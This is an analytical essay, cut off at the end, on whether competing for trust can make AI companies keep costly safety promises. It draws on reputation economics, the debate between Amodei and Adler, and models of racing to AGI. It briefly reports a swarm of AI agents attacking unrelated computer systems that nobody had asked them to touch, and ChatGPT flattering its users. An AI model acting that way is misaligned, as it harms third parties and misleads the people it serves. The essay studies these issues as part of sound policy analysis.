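# Can competing on trust make AI companies keep costly safety commitments?

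## What does it mean for an AI company to compete on trust?

A company competes on trust when it asks people to choose it because it will keep its word. Among the developers of large AI models, Anthropic makes this appeal most openly. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it with his sister Daniela and five other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI put too much weight on commercial products and too little on safety. Amodei told Kahn that the safety work turned out to help sales, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

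A costly commitment is a public promise that loses a company revenue, speed or market position when kept. For example, while a developer keeps its promise to hold back a dangerous model, a rival may sell a similar one. The dispute over trust in the AI industry is mostly about these commitments, rather than promises that cost a company almost nothing, such as publishing a list of principles.

### How a practice spreads from one company to its rivals

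Amodei argues that when a company behaves responsibly and gains by it, it leads its competitors to behave better too. He calls this a race to the top. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic aims to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety "something on which AI companies compete". In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring them about elsewhere, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

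The November essay describes several ways one company might improve the others. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better if it has detailed analyses of the risks. Neither of these needs competition. The market-like way is through hiring, which Amodei explains with an example. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, X, and an engineer with several job offers accepts Anthropic's and gives X as the reason. Amodei then asks the engineer to tell the companies they turned down about that reason. After a few recruits have done this, he reports, those companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail". Each has learned roughly how many engineers it lost because it lacked X.

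Amodei gives customers and the press a smaller role, saying that a similar dynamic "sometimes" operates through them. He also admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to push others to improve but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. In a footnote, he adds that a company that is not in the lead can still influence others this way, though less powerfully.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes the hiring mechanism but sees a way for it to misfire. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit at Anthropic have a reason to cite practice X whether or not it mattered to them. The rival then overestimates how much recruits care. Mowshowitz thinks the results are usually good anyway, but his point shows how much the mechanism depends on what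 rivals believe about recruits. Amodei's evidence for the mechanism is his own experience of hiring, and he gives no count of the practices that rivals adopted.

One case has a public record. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that requires the company to tighten its safeguards as its models become more capable of harm. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the other companies had all followed suit within a few months, and that Anthropic sometimes follows them. The dates partly support his claim. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, several companies began to publish such policies of their own accord from September 2023. In May 2024, however,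 sixteen companies agreed to do so at a government summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Twelve had published a policy when METR counted. Meta published its policy seventeen months after Anthropic did, and about nine months after the Seoul summit.

So governments may be partly responsible for the similar frameworks at rival companies. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that these frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. Even so, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic who thinks Anthropic's overall strategy is deeply flawed, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It seems likely that Anthropic had some influence, but nobody has measured how much of it came from recruits or customers rather than from publishing a document that others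 could copy.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness is a property of that other party. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) takes this distinction from philosophy and psychology, and adds that both depend on context, so a person may trust someone with one task but not another. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy, or distrust someone who is trustworthy. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "stupid", and gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him. She would rather people trust the trustworthy and no one else.

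A company's trust premium is the extra profit it earns because buyers believe it keeps its promises. The premium depends on what buyers believe, so a company that quietly breaks its promises keeps earning it until somebody finds out. An honest company with a poor reputation bears the cost of keeping its promises without earning the premium. Competition for trust therefore improves conduct only to the extent that buyers' beliefs match what companies do.

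*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives. Users may also trust the assistant and the company behind it to different degrees. A bank might rely on Claude to summarise contracts accurately while doubting that Anthropic would give up a profitable release for the public's sake. Much of the trust that AI companies advertise is about competence. Kate Jensen, then head of Anthropic's Americas business, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to "just work", meaning that it seldom invents facts and does what they ask. Strong sales on those grounds are weak evidence that customers believe the company's promises or would notice if it broke one.

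### Promises to users and promises about harm

The promises fall into two groups. The first group, safety commitments, are promises to limit harm from AI models. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models in 2026, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company had reason to be careful, because in its own tests Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of the Windows operating system. Anthropic had the models in February and released one for general use in June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei later wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted in Constantin's *"I take responsibility": Amodei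 defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026).

An integrity commitment is a promise to deal honestly with users. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains this promise in terms of trust. When someone asks Claude to compare mortgage rates, the company wants Claude's only incentive to be giving a helpful answer. This promise also costs Anthropic advertising revenue.

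Carrying no advertisements and building strong safeguards against hacking are both costly commitments, and Anthropic presents both as reasons to trust it. But if the company carried advertisements, its users would see them and would be the ones harmed. If it released a model with weak safeguards against hacking, most of its users might never know, and the damage could fall on people who had never heard of Claude. Economists have a separate idea for each half of this contrast.

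### What buyers can see

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying. An experience good, such as wine, has qualities the buyer can judge only by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Its typical example was repair work, since a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

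A single product can have attributes of all these kinds. When a software firm subscribes to an AI coding assistant, the price is a search attribute, because the firm can look it up before signing. Whether the assistant writes code that runs is an experience attribute, which the firm can judge after a week of use. Whether the provider really deletes the firm's prompts, or ran the safety tests it described, is a credence attribute, because the assistant behaves the same either way.

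Economists use "credence" in two senses, and AI products fit both. In the first, an expert seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses this case, in which a mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did. If an AI agent bills by the amount of text it processes and reports that a program needs rewriting from scratch, its user is in the same position as the mechanic's customer. In the second sense, buyers know what they want but cannot see how the seller produced it. The standard example is shoppers who want tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. Most costly commitments by AI companies are of this second kind. A customer may want a model that its maker tested properly before release, but cannot tell from using the model whether that happened.

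Even experience attributes, which buyers can judge through use, can be a problem. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) simulates a market where buyers discover an AI system's quality only by using it, and so many systems are on sale that trying one hardly helps them choose the next. Bad systems can then keep selling alongside good ones. A simple accuracy badge can reduce the harm, provided that a low rating reliably identifies the bad systems.

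For credence goods there is experimental evidence on whether reputation keeps sellers honest, and it is discouraging. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 people trade in a laboratory. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment and did not know which. The seller did know. A seller who supplied the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one, and charged the high price, earned *p*ₕ − *c*ₗ, the high price minus the low cost. An honest seller earned *p*ₕ − *c*ₕ, which is less. The experimenters then varied four things:

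- whether sellers had to supply a treatment good enough for the buyer's need (liability);
- whether buyers could check which treatment they had received (verifiability);
- whether buyers could recognise a seller from earlier trades (reputation);
- whether buyers could choose among sellers (competition).

Liability had a large effect on how well the market worked. Verifiability had a small effect at best, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers without liability still often supplied too little. For experience goods, however, earlier experiments that Dulleck and colleagues cite found that reputation did improve trade.

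AI companies' customers have more information than the laboratory buyers in one way and less in another. The laboratory buyers knew only their own dealings with a seller, whereas AI customers can also read what journalists and security researchers find. But the laboratory buyers learned whether the treatment had worked, while someone who pays for a model that its maker promised to test gets no similar feedback about the testing.

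### Harm to people outside the sale

External harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Economists call it a negative externality, and factory smoke is the textbook example. An AI product causes external harm when someone uses the model to attack a third party, or when the model attacks one by itself. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage.

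This problem would remain even if buyers were fully informed. A software firm might know exactly how weak its AI provider's safeguards against bioweapons are and still see no business reason to pay for better ones, because it does not expect to be the victim. It may even prefer weaker safeguards. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. Biologists run into the refusals and get little private benefit in return.

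The two ideas together sort the promises that a buyer of an AI assistant might hear:

| Promise | When the buyer can tell | Who suffers if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The code it writes will run | Within days of use | The buyer |
| No advertisements appear beside its answers | On first use | The user |
| The provider keeps no copy of the customer's prompts | Perhaps never | The buyer |
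| No general release until safeguards against hacking are ready | Perhaps only after an attack | Mostly outsiders |

Changing a promise's wording can also move it to a different row of the table. Anyone can see whether an advertisement is on the screen, but it is far harder to detect whether a company has let a paying sponsor influence the wording of an answer.

### Four conditions

Suppose that a company has promised to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, and that a rival is about to release something similar. An early release would bring in several months of revenue. Fear of losing buyers' trust can outweigh that revenue only under these conditions:

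1. Buyers value the promise.
2. Buyers can tell whether the company is keeping it.
3. Buyers can leave if the company breaks it.
4. The company cares enough about future sales to give up money now.

The threat of lost business works only if four conditions hold. Customers must care about the safeguard, or they will not miss it. They must be able to tell when it has lapsed, or they will go on paying, so the threat depends heavily on the detection probability, the chance that buyers learn of a broken promise in a given period. They must also be able to switch providers. A firm that has built its own products around one provider's models may learn of the breach, complain, and stay. Finally, the AI company must care enough about future business. A company that needs cash this quarter, or believes that the next two years will decide who wins the whole market, may knowingly accept the later loss.

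The same test applies to recruits, who in some respects pass it more easily than customers do. People who choose to work on AI safety often care about harm to outsiders for its own sake. Once hired, they can see things that no customer sees, and skilled engineers can usually find another job. That may be why Amodei's main example is about hiring. But a race to the top also requires rivals to notice that they are losing people or sales, and to connect the loss with the practice they lack.

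### Faults that annoy customers and risks that do not

Steven Adler published the main opposing view, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, in April 2025. Adler formerly led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's author page. He agrees that competition can make AI companies fix problems. That month, ChatGPT had begun to flatter its users absurdly. Users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive announced on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that same day. Anthropic's models also had trustworthiness problems at the time, and Adler expected that whichever company found a fix first would put pressure on the other.

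Flattery meets the conditions about buyers well because users dislike it, notice it within minutes, and can open a competing product. Adler objects that every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, while competition may move only some of them, and slowly. He calls this the adoption problem and gives Meta's seventeen-month delay as an example. The objection is strongest for external harm, since one careless developer can cause a disaster however careful the others are. Adler wants minimum practices that bind everyone, which he describes as lifting up the floor. He also notes that Anthropic has never, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top would be enough without them.

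Other writers view competition more or less favourably than Adler does. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. That is plausible wherever customers want a model that follows instructions, but it doesn't address customers whose instructions are dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's "top" is still badly inadequate, and that by leading the field the company draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial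 race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote.

In the November essay, Amodei calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", and the race to the top "a powerful way to counteract it". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says that people underestimate it because it works implicitly and through many separate decisions. He also asks in the essay for laws on testing, auditing and the pace of AI development. He and Adler therefore agree that competition needs to be backed by minimum legal requirements, but differ over how much it can achieve beyond them. As evidence that the effect is strong, Amodei cites his conversations with recruits and the occasions on which Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those occasions are evidence that one company will sometimes accept losses to keep its promises, but not that its rivals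 then did the same. The best record on that question so far is the uneven spread of safety policies after 2023.

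## When is a good reputation worth what it costs to keep?

A good reputation is an asset that its owner can use up for short-term profit. A restaurant with loyal customers can buy cheaper meat and earn more until the customers notice. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out when a seller who cares only about money will protect its reputation instead. Most of their examples are ordinary products such as hamburgers and aspirin, but the same reasoning applies to an AI developer's promise to test its models before release.

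### Why an honest seller must earn a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps sellers honest when no court or regulator enforces their promises. In their model, cheating is as easy as possible to detect after a sale. Customers cannot judge quality above some minimum before they buy, but they discover it afterwards and tell every other customer at no cost. By the next period everyone knows who cheated, and nobody forgets. All sellers have the same technology, and their managers want as much wealth as possible and place no value on honesty for its own sake.

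Klein and Leffler showed that even this much gossip does not keep every seller honest. Under perfect competition, rivals push the price down until it just covers the cost of making a good product. A seller who stays honest then earns nothing above its costs in any future period, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It makes more by selling one batch of shoddy goods at the full price and leaving the market. Customers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for anything above the minimum quality, and the good product disappears from the market even though they would have paid what it cost to make.

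The remedy is for customers to pay more than the good product costs to make, so that an honest seller has a continuing profit to lose. The seller will stay honest if the present value of that profit is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. This extra payment, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", is a trust premium.

A higher price also makes cheating more tempting, since the cheat can sell as many shoddy goods as possible at that price. Klein and Leffler found that a large enough premium can still deter cheating unless the cheat can expand enormously. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, its extra output would have to be more than twenty times what it would have sold honestly. Money is their example of a product for which no premium is enough, because an issuer can print more of it for almost nothing. Governments have generally taken over the supply. AI models are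 also cheap to copy, but running them takes a lot of computing power. A developer that dropped its safeguards probably could not multiply its sales twentyfold before anyone noticed.

High profits normally attract new sellers who undercut the old ones, but here undercutting fails because customers would distrust anyone who charged less. Sellers instead compete by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as shop signs and advertising campaigns. This spending acts as collateral. Even if an expensive advertisement contains no useful information about the product, it shows customers that the seller expects years of profitable business and would lose its investment by cheating. Only money the seller cannot recover counts, so an AI company's data centres are weak collateral. The company could rent them to another developer, whereas it has no other use for a reputation for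 caution. Selling many products under one name adds to the collateral, provided that customers who catch the seller cheating on one product stop buying the others.

### How much will a company pay to keep its word?

In a simple version of the theory, keeping a safety promise is worthwhile for a company only up to a certain cost. Suppose that an AI developer has promised to run a long series of safety tests before each release. While it keeps the promise, it earns a profit of *m* per period after paying for the tests. Skipping them would save it *c* per period. In any period when it skips them, buyers find out with probability *q*, and the company then earns nothing ever again. A profit one period from now is worth a fraction *d* of the same profit today. Economists call this fraction the discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient company.

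A company that always keeps its promise has profits worth

*V* = *m* + *md* + *md*² + … = *m* / (1 − *d*).

Now suppose that it skips the tests once and then goes back to running them. It gains *c* immediately. With probability *q* it loses all its later profits, which are worth *dV* today. So the company keeps its promise if

*c* ≤ *q* × *dV* = *m* × *d* × *q* / (1 − *d*).

The limit is the same for a company that plans to skip the tests in every period until buyers catch it. Its expected profits are worth (*m* + *c*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)), which is more than *V* exactly when *c* is above the limit.

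If *m* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the later profits are worth 90. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI company. If buyers have an even chance of discovering a breach in each period, the company will bear a cost of up to 45 per period to keep its word, more than four times its profit. If the chance is one in twenty, it will bear only 4.5. The table shows the highest cost it will bear at different levels of patience.

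| Detection probability | Patient company (*d* = 0.9) | Impatient company (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A company also has less to lose if its business will soon end. Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, in which everyone knows the date of the last sale. The seller will cheat on that sale because it has no later business to lose, so customers will not pay a premium for it. The sale before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. No premium is high enough to prevent this. But premiums can still prevent cheating if customers know that the business will end but not when.

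Growth makes a promise easier to keep. Klein and Leffler point out that a seller whose business is expanding has more to lose in the future relative to what it could gain by cheating today. In the example with an even chance of detection, expected profit growth of 5 per cent each period would raise the limit from 45 to about 86. AI companies with fast-growing sales therefore have more reason to keep their promises, as long as they expect the growth to last.

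The simple version overstates the punishment, because customers rarely all leave for good. *Asymmetry of Customer Loss and Recovery Under Endogenous Partnerships*, which combines a model with evidence from individual firms, describes customers leaving quickly after a bad signal and coming back slowly. If all the developer's customers returned after five periods, the limit in the same example would fall from 45 to about 18. More generally, *m* should include only the profit the company would lose.

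The inequality does not include the size of the harm a broken promise would cause. If two companies have the same profits, patience and risk of discovery, both will bear the same maximum cost to keep their promises, even if one has promised to keep users' chats private and the other to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Greater harm to outsiders strengthens the incentive to keep a promise only if it would drive away more buyers or make the breach easier to discover. A disaster might do both, but the company must choose its safeguards beforehand, when it may think a disaster unlikely.

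The inequality accounts only for the fear of losing buyers. Some companies will keep commitments that cost more than the limit, because their leaders care about safety for its own sake or fear that staff would resign over a breach.

### When buyers cannot easily check

Carl Shapiro asked how large a premium buyers must pay for sellers to keep a good reputation. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that the premium stops sellers from cutting quality for a quick gain and repays them for what they spent on building a reputation. In the model in the working version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, each firm sells one unit per period and chooses its quality each time. Buyers expect the quality that the firm supplied last time. A new firm has no record, so it must sell good products at the price of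 the worst ones until buyers learn their quality. Its later premium only makes up for these early losses, so a trusted company's high profits do not prove that it has a monopoly.

In the basic case, the premium must be at least the interest rate times the saving from cheating. If the interest rate is 10 per cent per period and cheating saves 20, a premium of 2 is enough. Shapiro then considered qualities that buyers may fail to notice even after use, such as safety features. For these, the minimum premium is the basic one divided by the chance that buyers notice. If that chance is one in twenty, the premium rises from 2 to 40, which is twice the saving from cheating.

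This is the earlier condition written from the buyer's side. If *r* is the interest rate, then *d* = 1/(1 + *r*), and the inequality becomes *m* ≥ *rc*/*q*.

Buyers may not be willing to pay that much. Klein and Leffler note that the premium needed to keep a seller honest can exceed what the better product is worth to its customers, who then settle for the minimum quality. The market for a credence attribute, which buyers cannot judge even after use, can fail this way without anyone breaking a promise. A software firm might pay a little extra for an AI model that its provider had tested thoroughly. But if the provider could skip the tests with little risk of discovery, that small premium would not keep it honest, and a customer who understood this would not pay it.

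Delay has a similar effect. In Shapiro's working paper, if buyers take several periods to discover the quality of what they bought, the premium grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods, as long as the interest rate is low. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag. If sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed.

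Legal minimum standards can make reputation work better by limiting how much a company saves by cheating, which reduces the temptation. Suppose that careful testing costs 50 and the least that a company can get away with costs 10, so that cheating saves 40. A law that raises the minimum to 30 reduces the saving to 20 and halves the premium that honest companies need. This adds to Adler's case for lifting up the floor, since a minimum standard restrains the most careless developers and also makes it cheaper for careful ones to be believed. Shapiro notes a drawback, which is that some buyers would have preferred the cheap product that the law removes. The law also helps only if someone enforces it, and a regulator may be no better able than customers to tell whether a company ran its tests.

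### Does competition help?

The race to the top depends on competition between AI companies, which can both strengthen and weaken the incentive to keep a good reputation. Customers who stop trusting a company can switch to a rival, so losing their trust does more damage. But rivals also push prices down, so a company earns less from being trusted.

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, shows how customers' freedom to leave can keep firms working hard. In his model, good firms choose between high and low effort, while bad firms always make a low effort. Even a firm that makes a high effort sometimes disappoints its customers. Customers pay in advance and cannot see the effort, but they can see firms' prices and whether the product turned out well. They can also switch firms freely.

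Hörner, borrowing an argument from the economist Bengt Holmström, says that a monopolist in this position gradually loses its reason to try. After years of good results, its customers are sure the firm is good and blame any failure on bad luck. Since a failure now does it almost no harm, the firm starts to slack. Competition prevents this because customers then judge whether the firm is better than its rivals, not just whether it is good. In the equilibria that Hörner studies most closely, customers leave after a single bad result, even if they are almost certain that the firm was unlucky, because they can go to a firm with no bad results. The threat of losing customers keeps good firms working hard, but some of them go out of business through bad luck.

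In the basic version of the model, established firms end up charging a premium that depends on what Hörner calls the quality of monitoring. Let α be the chance of a good result after high effort, and β the chance after low effort. The premium is then

cost of effort × interest rate ÷ ((α − β)/α).

If careful work succeeds 70 per cent of the time and careless work 35 per cent, the quality of monitoring, which plays the same part as *q* in the simple version, is 0.5. If a developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities, its ordinary customers get results just as good as before, so α equals β and the quality of monitoring is zero. No premium is then high enough, however many rivals there are.

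Hörner adds that his result fails if switching is costly. Once customers are nearly certain that their firm is good, one failure hardly changes their minds, so even a small switching cost keeps them from leaving. He also doubts that competition makes much difference when customers have poor information and quality is expensive to control. For AI companies, this suggests that competition will do a lot to maintain the quality of code, since customers can tell whether it runs, but much less to maintain testing that customers never see.

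Customers can have this power even in an industry with only two firms. *Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004) studies such a market, where customers discipline one firm by moving to the other when quality falls below a level they will tolerate.

In *Imperfect competition and commitment*, Bar-Isaac (2004) examines how price competition affects a firm's incentive to keep its quality high. The firm will do so if the short-term cost is no more than the value of a good reputation minus the value of a bad one. Bar-Isaac points out that competition can reduce all three amounts, because both kinds of reputation earn less and a firm with a smaller market share has fewer units to make well. The overall effect depends on which amount falls fastest.

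Some invented numbers show how this can happen. With *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 as before, a company will bear a cost of up to 4.5 times the profit it would lose in each period without buyers' trust. With no rivals, it earns 10 if buyers trust it and 8 if they do not, because they have nowhere else to go. It would lose 2, so it will bear a cost of up to 9. With a few rivals, it earns 7 with trust and 1 without, so the limit rises to 27. With dozens of rivals, it earns 2 with trust and nothing without, so the limit falls back to 9.

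In Bar-Isaac's own model, one firm chooses its quality each period while its rivals always produce high quality. Everyone sees the firm's quality after buying, and if it is ever low, they expect low quality from then on. In one numerical example, the firm can credibly promise high quality when it has between 3 and 23 rivals, but not when it has fewer or more. In another, it is better off with four rivals than with three, because the fourth makes its promise credible. The promise always stops being credible when the number of rivals becomes very large.

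This seems to contradict Hörner, whose firms keep a premium even under perfect competition, but the two models differ in what customers infer from a firm's offer. In Hörner's model, customers take an unusually low price as a sign that the firm will cut corners, so firms cannot gain by undercutting each other. Bar-Isaac assumes that customers infer nothing about quality from how much a firm sells, so competition pushes the price down to cost. His assumption seems closer to the AI market in this respect, because AI prices also fall for technical reasons and buyers are therefore unlikely to treat a price cut as evidence of skipped safety tests.

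Neither paper gives an ideal number of AI companies, and Bar-Isaac's examples show only that the effect of more competition can go either way. Customers who are unhappy with one leading developer can already switch to one of several others, so another entrant would add little to the threat of leaving and might do more to reduce the premium.

### Why a reputation can wear away

Evidence of a breach is often unclear, although the discussion so far has assumed that buyers either discover a breach or do not. If a company that promised thorough testing cuts a week from one test programme, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke its promise or the tests went quickly.

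Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a company cannot profit from such uncertainty forever. In their model, set out in full in a 2003 version of the paper, buyers think the company may be one of two types. A committed company keeps its promise in every period, whatever the cost. An ordinary company maximises its profits and may imitate a committed one as long as that is profitable. In their example, an ordinary company that buyers trust earns 2 in a period when it keeps its promise and 3 when it breaks it.

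The theorem assumes that each buyer deals with the company once but sees the public record of earlier results. Any result can follow from any conduct, so no single result proves a breach, but over a long enough record, how often results are good or bad would show how the company behaves. It also assumes that buyers have one best response to a company that always keeps its promise, and that keeping the promise would not be in an ordinary company's interest if it dealt with buyers only once.

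Under these assumptions, buyers eventually learn whether a company is committed or ordinary. Once they are confident that it is committed, one poor result hardly affects their opinion, so an ordinary company can get away with occasional small lapses. No single lapse reveals its type, but together the lapses raise the frequency of bad results, and buyers eventually recognise that the company is ordinary. If a company really is committed, the growing record counts in its favour.

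A reputation can still be valuable under this theorem. Cripps and colleagues accept an earlier finding that a patient company can earn nearly as much, on average, as if it could bind itself to its promise. The theorem also sets no deadline for a false reputation to collapse, and the collapse could take longer than the commercial life of several generations of AI models. Finally, the theorem assumes that buyers see only noisy evidence of breaches. If they could see every breach clearly, the first one would expose the company, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely.

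Changes in a company can also renew buyers' uncertainty about it. Cripps and colleagues mention models in which a firm's type changes at random over time, so buyers never become completely sure of it and each new result still matters. A change of chief executive or owner might have this effect at an AI company. Buyers would have less reason to rely on the old record, and the new leaders would have more reason to build their own.

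### Good news and bad news

The incentive also depends on the kind of event buyers learn from. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm that can invest in its quality or let it decline, and defines the firm's reputation as the market's belief about that quality. In a draft that describes the model in detail, quality stays high or low until a random shock makes it obsolete. The firm's new quality then depends on how much it was investing when the shock arrived. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality, and they pay a price equal to the probability they assign to quality being high. The firm invests when the rate of shocks times the extra value of having high quality is greater than the cost of investing.

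In some markets, customers learn mainly from good news, such as a successful drug trial or an actor's Oscar. If only a high-quality firm can produce such a breakthrough, a single one convinces everybody that the firm is good. A firm with a poor reputation gains most from that, so it works hard, while one that everybody already admires gains little and makes less effort. Reputations therefore tend to move towards the middle.

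In other markets, customers learn mainly from bad news, as when a computer's battery explodes or a patient sues a doctor. If only low-quality firms can suffer such a breakdown, a single one destroys a firm's reputation. Firms with good reputations then have the most to lose, so they work hardest. A firm that has already lost its reputation has little reason to invest, so the gap between good and bad reputations tends to grow. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu that fits this pattern. After receiving negative feedback, a seller became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

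These patterns apply to the extreme cases, in which one event settles what customers believe about a firm. When the evidence is imperfect and investment is cheap, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that there is always an equilibrium in which firms with low reputations invest in quality and firms with very high reputations don't. Customers are already so confident in the highly reputed firms that a single event barely changes their opinion.

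Buyers learn about an AI model's capabilities largely from good news, such as a high benchmark score, but about its safety mostly from bad news, such as an accident or a leaked document, because they rarely notice the attacks that a safeguard prevents. If so, the fear of losing a good reputation is strongest among developers that already have one, and has the least effect on those that buyers already distrust or that never marketed themselves as safe. This is another reason to doubt, as Adler does, that competition will influence every developer.

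A company can also produce good news about its own safety, for example by publicly delaying a profitable release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The good-news case suggests that such a step helps a company most when it still has to prove itself, and that a developer already famous for caution would gain less by repeating it.

Bad news about one company may also harm others. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm made a product, and note that when they don't, the whole industry loses future sales. After a serious accident, the public might lose confidence in AI companies generally, including those that had kept their promises. The company at fault would then bear only part of the losses it caused, and careful companies would benefit less from their care.

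## Does the incentive survive a race to build the most powerful AI?

A company protects its reputation for the sake of later sales. It has less reason to do so if it expects those sales to become unimportant before customers can punish it for breaking a promise. Many people in the AI industry expect this because they see companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can, and think the first to succeed will gain an enormous advantage. Such a race leaves customers less time to punish a broken promise, and winning it may be worth more to a company than all its customers' business.

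### A shorter future and a larger prize

Consider again the developer that has promised to run safety tests before each release. With a profit of 10 per period, a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of detection, it will bear a cost of up to 45 per period in a steady market. Now suppose that each period also brings a 40 per cent chance that the race ends and reputation stops mattering. The discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the highest cost the company will bear becomes

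10 × 0.54 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 5.9.

The company's customers care about the tests as much as before and are just as likely to discover a breach, but the company will now skip any tests that cost more than 5.9 per period.

The prize gives the company another reason to skip the tests. If the prize is worth 10,000 and skipping the tests raises the company's chance of winning by one percentage point, skipping them gains the company 100 on average. That is more than either limit, and even more than the 90 that the company would bear in a steady market if buyers discovered every breach.

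These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on how much companies think they would gain by winning. With a prize of 500, the same percentage point would be worth only 5, and the fear of losing customers could outweigh it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. The race may also have no clear end. If customers can still choose among several AI companies after one reaches AGI, a good reputation keeps much of its value.

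Trust might help a company win, because AI companies pay for computing power partly with money from customers. Suppose that being caught skipping the tests would lower the developer's chance of winning by two percentage points. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, it would lose 100 on average by skipping them, which cancels the gain. But this works only if customers find out and leave while the race is still on, and if investors do not replace the lost revenue.

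### Why racing companies cut back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much teams dislike a rival's success.

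Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

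or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50 to 80 per cent as the number of teams grows. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety.

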